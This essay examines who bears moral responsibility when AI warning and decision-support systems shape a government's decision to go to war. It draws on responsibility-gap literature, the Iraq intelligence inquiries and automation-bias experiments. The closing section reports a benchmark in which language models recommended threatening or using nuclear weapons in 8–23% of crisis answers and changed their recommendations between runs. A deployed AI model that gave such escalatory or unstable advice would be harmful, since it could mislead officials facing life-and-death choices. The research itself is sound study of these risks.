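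Decisions to start a war differ from Go in ways that weaken the excuse. Go has fixed rules, an agreed way of winning and unlimited practice games. Invasions are rare, so a system that predicts them can't easily build up the track record that would make it reasonable to trust surprising advice to attack. Simpson admits that even in an ordinary campaign, training can't reproduce a real enemy who adapts.

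Political leaders also choose the aims that commanders receive. AlphaGo was designed to ignore its margin of victory, which mattered little in a game, but Simpson notes that a similar design choice could matter a great deal in real life. A system built to maximise the chance of winning a war might recommend attacking first, when a minister would rather accept some military disadvantage and keep negotiating. A minister who follows that advice also accepts its aim, and can be blamed for that even without understanding the calculation. The unpredictability of a brilliant system is therefore a better excuse for a general planning a campaign than for a government starting a war.

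### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the debate has focused too much on blame. They call the gap that Matthias described a culpability gap. Large organisations could produce such gaps long before machine learning, but AI adds new excuses by making outcomes harder to predict and control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can rely on an excuse will take less care. This gap is probably narrow in decisions to start a war, because it arises only if the warning was good enough to act on and everyone involved did their job well.

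A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor uses AI to make a diagnosis and can't tell the patient the reasons for it. The same gap could badly damage a cabinet, where ministers test the case for war by asking each other for reasons. If the defence minister can say only that the system rates an invasion as likely, the foreign minister has no reasons to challenge, even if the system is right.

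Officials may also be unable to explain themselves to a forum in Bovens's sense, such as a parliament. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this public accountability gap arises partly because discretion has shifted from ordinary officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. In some US states, contractors that ran digital welfare systems could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. In the invented ministry, whoever set the alarm level made a political choice, but parliament would question the minister, who might not know that anyone had made it.

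An active responsibility gap arises when people don't see that they have a duty to prevent future harm, or see it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An analyst who labels pictures of troop movements may think of the job as sorting images, not as contributing to a decision about war. A duty officer may know that someone should question an alarm, but lack the training to do it or the confidence to resist an impatient superior.

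Several people were careless in the invented case, so there was no culpability gap. But the minister could not have explained the alarm to the cabinet or parliament, and nobody made sure the ministry tested the system on exercises.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to address all four gaps through "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018, which sets two conditions for the software, people and organisation as a whole.

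- **Tracking** requires the combination to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing** requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and can't do. The same person must also be aware that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to live up to that role.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and approval alone doesn't satisfy them. Simpson imagines a sailor who must hold down a button while a ship's gun fires at 1,000 drones in five seconds. The sailor is formally in control but can't judge any of the targets.

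After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the tracking condition to identify others who may share the blame, by asking whose plans the car was serving. Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and state authorities had allowed this because they wanted to attract technology companies.

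The invented warning system would fail the tracking condition if its alarm depended on the number and position of tanks but not on an announcement of a planned exercise. It would also fail if the briefing left out a disagreement the minister would have thought important. It would fail the tracing condition if the engineers understood its errors but did not think decisions about war concerned them, while the minister took the decision seriously but did not understand the errors.

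The tracing condition also answers Matthias's claim that unpredictability excuses everyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a properly trained commander can be to blame for knowingly using an unpredictable system that kills civilians, even if the commander doesn't know how the system works inside. A minister who knows that a warning is unreliable is in the same position. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave open how much understanding is "sufficient", and a ministry could meet both conditions and still make an honest mistake.

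### What the critics deny

Oimann divides the debate over responsibility gaps into three questions: whether they exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. She attributes part of the disagreement over the first question to the analogies people use. People tend to find a gap if they compare an autonomous weapon to a soldier, but not if they think of it as a tool. Neither analogy suits a decision-support system, which replaces an adviser and leaves a person to give the order.

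In a 2019 article, Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Sven Nyholm similarly treats the weapon as collaborating with the people who start and supervise it, like a child gardening while a parent watches. Oimann objects that commanders could then take the blame merely because of their rank, even though they did not train the weapon and can't predict what it will do.

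When AI only advises, control is much less of a problem, because someone chose to deploy the system and someone else gave the order, and both can be asked to justify what they did. But the argument for a gap then depends on ignorance, which people in command can still have. Kiener (2025) goes further than Himmelreich and finds an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. His view refutes the claim that a responsible person must be missing, but it settles who deserves blame only if at least one of those people also meets the conditions for blame. Officials might instead accept responsibility in advance, although *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a declaration can be enough.

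Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap and treats responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to machines. An interview with him, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, distinguishes attributing an act to someone from holding them accountable and from asking them to answer for it. In later work, Tigard counts restricting a machine's uses or rewriting its code as a kind of sanction. Oimann replies that present weapons are not moral agents, because their original software and hardware still limit what they can decide.

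Tigard's approach works better for advice, because it doesn't matter much whether anyone can sanction the system. Parliament can ask the minister why the government relied on the system. But a minister who answers fully and honestly may have done nothing wrong. Tigard therefore gives good reason to think that people can keep demanding answers, but not that someone always deserves blame.

In 2016 Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons to bridges to argue that a disaster for which no one is to blame is not a special problem. As Oimann explains, engineers build a bridge to an agreed standard, and someone is at fault if it collapses under conditions it should have withstood. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, there may be no one at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not decide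 alone how much risk the public must accept. This reply is even stronger when AI gives advice on war. Engineers can estimate how often severe storms occur, but there is no comparable record of AI warnings before wars, and no public has agreed on how many mistaken wars it would tolerate.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists to say when responsibility gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. He rejects Sparrow's claim that such gaps would make a war unjust. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Champagne is right that the word "gap" suggests something is missing, but that doesn't show that anything is missing when a careful government makes an honest mistake. Königs's optimism is easier to accept about blame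 than about explanation, because the families of soldiers killed in a training exercise would still deserve to know why the soldiers died.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are good. He says that people sometimes face choices in which every option is seriously wrong, and that being responsible for such a choice is a heavy burden. Letting a machine choose can reduce that burden, but only if people accept that some gaps are good. His argument suits a machine that makes the choice itself, such as one that decides which of two ships to defend when it can't save both. When a system only gives advice, the minister still makes the choice and can escape the burden only by pretending that the system decided. In a decision to start a war, the burden is also useful because a leader who expects to carry it has a reason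 to hesitate.

Oimann and Tollon question the terms of the debate in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), tracing much of it to an older dispute about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, matter. If being responsible largely means being a fit target for resentment, then when a minister is blameless, the victims' families have no fit target for theirs. If it mainly means having had control and knowledge, the families' anger may be understandable without showing that anyone deserves it.

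*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes to replace it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A similar distinction would help an inquiry into the invented strike. If someone was responsible but nobody can find out who, the ministry needs better records. If the engineers controlled the alarm level but only the minister had authority over war, better records would reveal the problem, but to fix it the ministry would have to change who decides what.

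## The view that many people share responsibility

Most of the people involved in a mistaken strike contributed to it, but few could have caused it alone. On the view that many people share responsibility, the minister, the engineers and the officials who passed along the briefing note each answer for what they did or failed to do. This differs from treating the ministry as a group agent that is itself to blame, because every part of the responsibility belongs to a particular person. It is difficult to work out who is responsible for which part.

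### Personal responsibility in a large organisation

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He argued that the two usual responses to it distort responsibility. One assigns all of the responsibility to the person at the top of the hierarchy, and the other assigns it all to the organisation.

Leaders may lose very little by accepting responsibility for everything. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) repeats his earlier complaint about officials' "regular incantations" of "I accept full responsibility". The phrase reassures the public, makes the leader look brave and often ends the search for anyone else who was at fault.

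Blaming only the organisation treats everyone in the ministry alike, so the analyst who disagreed is just as guilty or innocent as whoever omitted the disagreement. Individuals also still bear many of the consequences. Thompson doesn't object to fining or condemning an organisation, as long as the inquiry doesn't stop there.

Thompson would judge each official by two ordinary conditions for blame: whether the official's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he explains why three familiar excuses often fail under these conditions.

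The first excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a bureaucracy, where several officials could have signed the same form. But if the excuse were accepted, each of them could use it and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in the absence of any other sufficient act.

Another excuse, ignorance, fails if a senior official should have known that a subordinate was likely to make that kind of mistake, even if the official did not foresee the particular one. The invented minister could not have guessed which doubt the note left out, but any experienced minister knows that short briefings tend to leave out doubts.

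Officials also say that they had no choice, by which they usually mean that all their choices were bad. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is responsible for his choice, though not for the storm. Similarly, a duty officer with three minutes to forward an alarm or hold it back is responsible for that choice, but not for the time limit.

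Being one cause among many doesn't make someone responsible for everything that followed, so Thompson recommends describing outcomes narrowly. For example, one identifiable person may be responsible for approving a warning system that nobody had tested on military exercises, even if nobody in the ministry is responsible for "the war". In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) adds that one official can be more responsible than another without their owing compensation in proportion.

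### When a group knows more than its members

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues use the term "problem of many hands" only when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not reasonable to hold any of the individuals responsible for it, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. Even a perfect investigation of such a case would find no responsible individual, which makes it harder than Thompson's problem, where responsible people may well exist and the main difficulty is identifying them.

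This can happen when knowledge is scattered. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, an article about Volkswagen, quotes the book's explanation that a group might foresee a harm by combining what its members know, although no member could foresee it alone. Suppose, in a variation on the invented case, that an engineer knows the warning system has never been given data from an exercise, and a diplomat knows that the neighbour is about to hold one. Together they would predict a false alarm. If neither had any reason to contact the other, the ministry may be at fault for failing to connect them while both are innocent.

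Such cases may be rarer than they look. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short whenever people act together. In another paper, they distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Most failures in a ministry probably resemble fragmented responsibility. Even in the variation, somebody decided that engineers and diplomats would not review the system together, or should have noticed that nobody had considered a joint review. A void remains only if no one had reason to consider one, which would be hard to believe after the first such accident.

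Van de Poel and his colleagues also describe versions of the problem that concern future duties. A ministry, a software company and a cloud provider are separate organisations and may have no common aim, but it can still be reasonable to expect them to organise to prevent a harm. They propose that the people involved help develop the procedure for dividing up the duties. The book's reviewer doubts that people who disagree about what fairness means will agree on a fair division. A government that buys AI can more simply write the duties into the contract.

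### Measuring one person's contribution

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a way to measure an act's contribution to an outcome. An act scores 0 if it was not a cause of the outcome. Otherwise it scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the act decisive, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it.

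The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no voter could have changed the result alone. A supporter's vote would become decisive only if five others switched sides, making the vote 6 to 5. The number of switches needed, k, is therefore 5, and each voter scores 1/6. If the actual vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1.

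Suppose the invented strike would not have happened if any one of four acts had gone differently: the ministry chose a sensitive alarm level, the engineers did not test the system on exercises, an official left the analyst's disagreement out of the note, and the minister gave the order. Each act then scores 1. Suppose instead that two agencies had each sent the minister a false alarm and that either alarm would have been enough. The strike would depend on one alarm only if the other were removed, so each alarm scores 1/2, while the minister's order still scores 1.

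| | Other changes needed (k) | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning votes, 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Winning votes, 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Four acts, each necessary for the strike | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Two false alarms, either of them enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The totals differ because this measure scores each contribution separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among the contributors. If an inquiry discovers a fifth necessary act, such as a general's advice to hurry, that act scores 1 and nobody else's score falls. A minister therefore can't lower their own score by showing that the engineers' work was also necessary. Additional people do lower one another's scores when any one of them would have been enough to bring about the strike. But if three reviewers could each have stopped the note and none did, all three failures score 1, because each reviewer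 could have prevented the strike.

The scores depend on how someone describes the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a man with lung cancer: if an account of his illness leaves out smoking, people using it can't identify smoking as a cause. Halpern considers this an advantage, because it makes people argue about which account best represents what happened. Whoever decides what an inquiry may examine therefore has some control over whom it can find responsible.

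The measure captures causal contribution, which is different from blame. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman scores 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine score 0. But none knows who has the live bullets, so Chockler and Halpern give each a "degree of blame" of 1/10, the score each should have expected before firing. They allow the calculation to use what a person ought to have known instead of what they actually knew.

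This choice makes a large difference in the invented case. A minister who thinks that nine in ten alarms are genuine expects a one-in-ten chance of attacking a peaceful neighbour, so the degree of blame is 0.1. In the illustrative figures used earlier, 98 of 116 alarms were false, so a minister who should have known this has a degree of blame of about 0.84. The formula can't determine what the minister should have known.

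Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives, so even their degree of blame is not a moral judgment. They say that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done.

### The Iraq weapons estimates

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Searches afterwards found neither the expected stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. No AI was involved, but many people had handled the information before it reached the leaders, and several inquiries tried to establish what had gone wrong.

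Much of the American case for war in Iraq rested on a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them, according to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). The committee also found that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainties. It blamed "groupthink", which left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005). Analysts had built new judgments on old ones without carrying over the earlier doubts, and the public version of the estimate dropped phrases such as "we judge", which made opinions look like facts.

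In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. The evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also criticised the president's daily intelligence briefs for repeating claims so often that a few sources looked like many.

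The American inquiries were slower to examine the leaders. The commission found no sign that the administration had pressured analysts, but Time's *No Holds Barred* notes that the commission did not address whether senior officials had exaggerated the intelligence. Silberman said that it had no authority to consider how policymakers used the intelligence they received, according to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*. With these limits, the inquiry could not show what the leaders had contributed. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could therefore judge the commission's recommendations. The commission wanted leaders to push the agencies harder, but too much pushing by the White House might have been the problem.

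The Senate committee returned to the subject in 2008 and found that some of the administration's inaccurate statements did not rest on the agencies' judgments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The committee's Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had repeatedly presented unsubstantiated or contradicted intelligence as fact, the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* reports. Most of the committee's Republicans dissented.

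In Britain, Lord Butler's review reported in July 2004 that the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence without making clear how limited that intelligence was. Butler said that no single individual was to blame. Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report was more critical of the prime minister, Tony Blair. It found that the government had presented its judgments about the weapons with unjustified certainty, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body that assessed intelligence for ministers, should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established his claims "beyond doubt".

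Few of those involved suffered for their part. George Tenet, the CIA's director, resigned in June 2004, citing personal reasons (Toledo Blade, 2004), and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. The Carnegie Endowment's article links to a news report that CIA analysts who doubted a faulty source were "forced to leave". John Scarlett, who had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee when it produced the dossier, became head of the intelligence service MI6, as Butler's committee had publicly hoped he would. Blair told Parliament that he took full responsibility for any mistakes, and won the next election. The most prominent resignations in Britain over the dossier were at the BBC, whose chairman and director-general left after a judge criticised its report that the government had exaggerated the threat.

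Iraq was a problem of many hands in Thompson's sense, but probably not in van de Poel's. Some people had the relevant knowledge and shared it, such as the specialists in the US energy and state departments who disputed that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for a nuclear programme. If the failures are described narrowly, many were also the responsibility of identifiable people, such as those who removed the caveats or told the public that there was no doubt. The inquiries were much better at describing these failures than governments were at imposing consequences for them.

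### Responsibility for an institution's design

Thompson accepts that individual blame has limits, because the harm may be out of all proportion to the mistakes even after an inquiry has attributed each one to someone. In his 2014 article he therefore proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility. An inquiry first separates individual errors from defects in the organisation's structure. The government then appoints particular people to monitor the structure and correct it, or recommend corrections. If they neglect this duty, the public will know whom to blame, even if the next disaster is again the work of many hands. Thompson admits the irony that his solution adds more hands, but these would have precisely defined duties.

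He uses the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show why an inquiry should name people even if nobody wants to punish them. The commission chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. But its report stated that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign. An inquiry into the invented strike would leave reformers with the same problem if it found only that "concerns were not escalated".

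Thompson thinks that overseers need both independence and knowledge of the organisation they oversee. These can conflict, because the people who know an organisation best have often worked in it and have friends there. Overseers also need a single purpose. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, one US agency was responsible for both promoting and regulating offshore drilling. A ministry would repeat this mistake if the same office promoted a warning system and certified it as safe.

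Thompson's proposal could give leaders another way to avoid blame, by promising reforms instead of answering for what happened. He guards against this by requiring the inquiry to pursue individual responsibility as far as it can before it turns to design. Reforms can also become empty routines. In 2004, the Toledo Blade reported that Tenet's temporary successor, John McLaughlin, had announced a "devil's advocate" review for every future National Intelligence Estimate. Such a review is useful only if someone is responsible for making sure the devil's advocate can change the estimate.

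### What a machine adds

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers: many people build each system, developers dismiss faults as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes all four barriers worse.

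One reason is that machine learning hides important choices inside technical work. Cooper and colleagues describe a series of steps in which different people define the task, select the data, choose a type of model, train many versions and keep the one that scores best, which often means the one with the highest average accuracy. In the earlier illustration, 980 of every 1,000 troop movements were harmless, so a system that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time and would score higher than the one that was right 90% of the time. An engineer who chooses the measure of success may therefore decide how many false alarms are worth one real warning, years before any crisis. The Iraq inquiries could ask who had removed a caveat from a document, but an inquiry into an AI system might not know that anyone had made such a choice.

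Developers can also excuse a learning system's errors more easily than an ordinary program's. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with a promised accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, the developers can say they expected some errors, and if it performs worse, they can call the difference a bug. The supplier of the invented warning system could use either excuse. But as with Matthias's lifts, an expected error rate doesn't by itself excuse the people who chose to accept it.

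Developers often adapt a model that another company has trained, which adds to the number of people who may share responsibility for the system. It is then hard to say whether the original company should have warned against a use or the adapter should have checked that the model was suitable. Responsibility can be spread almost without limit. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* suggests that if a system picks up a bias from the English language, the whole community of English speakers, past and present, may bear some responsibility. That may be true in some sense, but it is useless to an inquiry, and Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about the problem.

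When several agencies reuse the same model, they may repeat the same errors. Suppose three agencies have separate warning systems, each of which wrongly flags 98 of 980 harmless troop movements. If their errors are unrelated, all three will flag only about one movement in common. If all three systems rely on one underlying model, they may flag the same 98, and a minister would see three agencies agree each time. Real systems would fall between these extremes. Repetition of Curveball's story had a similar effect, but some American specialists still disagreed about other parts of the case. A shared model could remove such disagreement before anyone considered the question.

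On Chockler and Halpern's measure, if ten unrelated systems each raised a false alarm, and any one alarm would have led to a strike, each alarm would score 1/10 for responsibility. If a single fault in a shared model produced all ten alarms, the fault would score 1, because without it there would have been no alarms. The person who introduced the fault might still deserve little blame, especially if they did not know that anyone would use the model to warn of war.

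Governments could take advantage of this complexity. In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) argues that dividing responsibility among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders can become "a mechanism of evasion", in which none of them takes full responsibility for the decision. His article is openly partisan about Israel's conduct, but the danger he describes does not depend on his view of that war. It comes more from how people talk about shared responsibility than from sharing it, since a leader's contribution doesn't shrink when others contribute too.

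In an inquiry, engineers can rerun a warning system with a different alarm level, or with the neighbour's announcement of an exercise added, and see whether the alarm still sounds. Nobody can do the same for the meetings of 2002 by restoring the caveats. Cooper and colleagues also regard tracing harms through reused models as a solvable technical problem. Rerunning the system can show which choices were decisive before the alarm reached a human, but not what the minister would have done with a better note. Engineers can run these tests only if the ministry has kept the exact version of the model and the data it received that night, and the people best able to run them may work for the supplier whose choices are in question.

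## Do officials still judge for themselves when a machine frames the choice?

People who blame the official, the institution or the makers disagree partly over a factual question, which is whether the person who signs the order still has enough control and knowledge to have made the decision. It is fair to expect ministers to notice when a machine is wrong if they usually can, but if hardly anyone can, the people who chose and built the system bear more of the responsibility. Researchers have tested parts of this question on members of the public, cadets and senior officers, and others have tested what language models recommend in a crisis. None of these studies observed a real cabinet deciding on war, so their evidence is indirect.

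### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in a security task, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own country's or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct, and also varied whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

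After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But changing an answer could improve it, since the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those who knew least about AI were correct in about half of their changes, and those who knew most in nearly 70%.

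In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

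Cadets and the public were almost equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, but these figures probably overstate their distrust of AI. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so cadets would have received AI advice about 524 times. The percentages are based on 516 trials, which is close to that total. They therefore seem to count as rejections the rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because switching to a wrong answer is always a mistake.

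Rejecting good advice can also kill people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were already more skilled at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The task was also much easier than judging a forecast of war, because a minister has no guide that shows what an invasion looks like a week before it begins. Someone who can't check the answer has to judge it mainly by how reliable the adviser is said to be.

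### Stated confidence, deadlines and explanations

The cadets were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats the cadets' response to testing as a sign of good judgment, since testing is a sensible reason to trust an adviser. But in this experiment the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. A minister who reads that a system is "right 90% of the time" is in a similar position unless somebody explains what the testers measured.

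More senior officers also respond to claims about accuracy. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in military AI, using descriptions that varied in nine ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for systems of moderate precision and 0.70 for those of maximum precision. Officers also placed more trust in systems that left humans some control and that were subject to international regulation. The officers were told to imagine Army forces using a new technology in a large war, and they did not have to act on its advice, though Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. The results show that claims of precision affect the attitudes of future generals, but not whether those generals would question a forecast of invasion.

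People's self-confidence matters too. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants who got every practice question right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) likewise found that self-confidence affected whether people followed an AI's recommendations, regardless of the AI's stated accuracy. A self-confident minister could therefore be more likely to dismiss an AI's alarm, whether it is false or real.

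There is less evidence on time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the deadline may not have been the cause. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, shares Marijan's worry that haste makes human judgment merely procedural. In Vuletić's example, software labels an ambiguous sensor reading as hostile movement, the label appears on screens at every level of command, and everyone starts their assessment from it. This is plausible, but Vuletić offers it as theory, without data to test it.

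Explanations may help less than hoped. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used an AI model's advice to predict strangers' incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Some also received a language model's written analysis. Presenting the analysis all at once or in steps did not significantly change how accurate people were or how much they relied on the AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which the best designs made people verify the output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. A longer briefing note might therefore have helped the invented minister little, and a requirement to check the alarm against the neighbour's announced exercises would probably have helped more.

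### Forming a view before or after the machine

Everyone in the aircraft experiments identified the aircraft before receiving advice, and knew there were only two possible answers. A minister usually gets the briefing note before forming a view, and sees only the possibilities that its writers chose to include. The experiments therefore show how far advice moves people who have already formed a view. They don't show what happens when software ranks the options or leaves one out, or when a note omits an analyst's dissent.

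The experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The low rates of automation bias among cadets may therefore be close to a best case. The experiments do suggest that officials could easily guard against the bias by writing down their own assessment before they see the machine's. This is only a reasonable guess, because nobody in the experiments saw the machine's advice first.

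Training individuals also has limited value if their instructions are bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that standard procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who followed such a rule would not be showing automation bias, and the senior people who wrote it would be at fault. This supports the view that the institution is responsible, even if most analysts are good at spotting errors when they are free to look.

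### Better answers with less independence

AI advice can greatly improve people's judgment. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AI systems answering questions. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and an AI chosen at random got a little over half. Together they got 81.7% right, more than the roughly three-quarters they would have got by always using whichever AI on the team was best for that question. Most often, a person started with a wrong answer and switched to a correct one from an AI.

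However, people rarely overruled the machines. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the available AI responses, and even highly confident people kept their own answer just 38.1% of the time. People still exercised judgment, because they had to recognise which suggestion was better, and they did this well.

That matters little in a quiz, which has a right answer to find, but it could matter a great deal in a cabinet, where the best option may be one that nobody has listed. Gains of this size aren't guaranteed either, since Lushenko cites research in which teams of humans and machines did worse than the best humans or AI working alone. Still, these gains make it harder to call a minister careless just for following a machine.

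### What language models recommend in a crisis

The more often officials choose from a machine's suggestions, the more it matters whether those suggestions are biased. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), developers are already building language-model tools to help senior officials with scenario planning.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company whose products include military planning software. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country the model advised, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios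 were crises in which the model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. A ministry's choice of supplier may therefore affect how often it receives such advice. The rate varied even more with the country being advised, from about 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

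In one version of each crisis, the researchers added statements that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and had no significant effect on the other five models. The researchers always added the statements together, so they can't tell which one had the effect. A worried official could easily type something similar without meaning to influence the answer.

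Many of the answers also changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who saw only one answer wouldn't know that another run might give a different one. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either. Gemini, the most consistent model in these crises, was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, although it did so in only 1.9% of answers.

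To test what a fixed list of options leaves out, Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. On arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperating on certain conditions every time. Most of the alternatives they proposed on other questions combined listed options or attached conditions to them. A list that looks complete can therefore omit a compromise, and an adviser told to pick from the list will not mention it.

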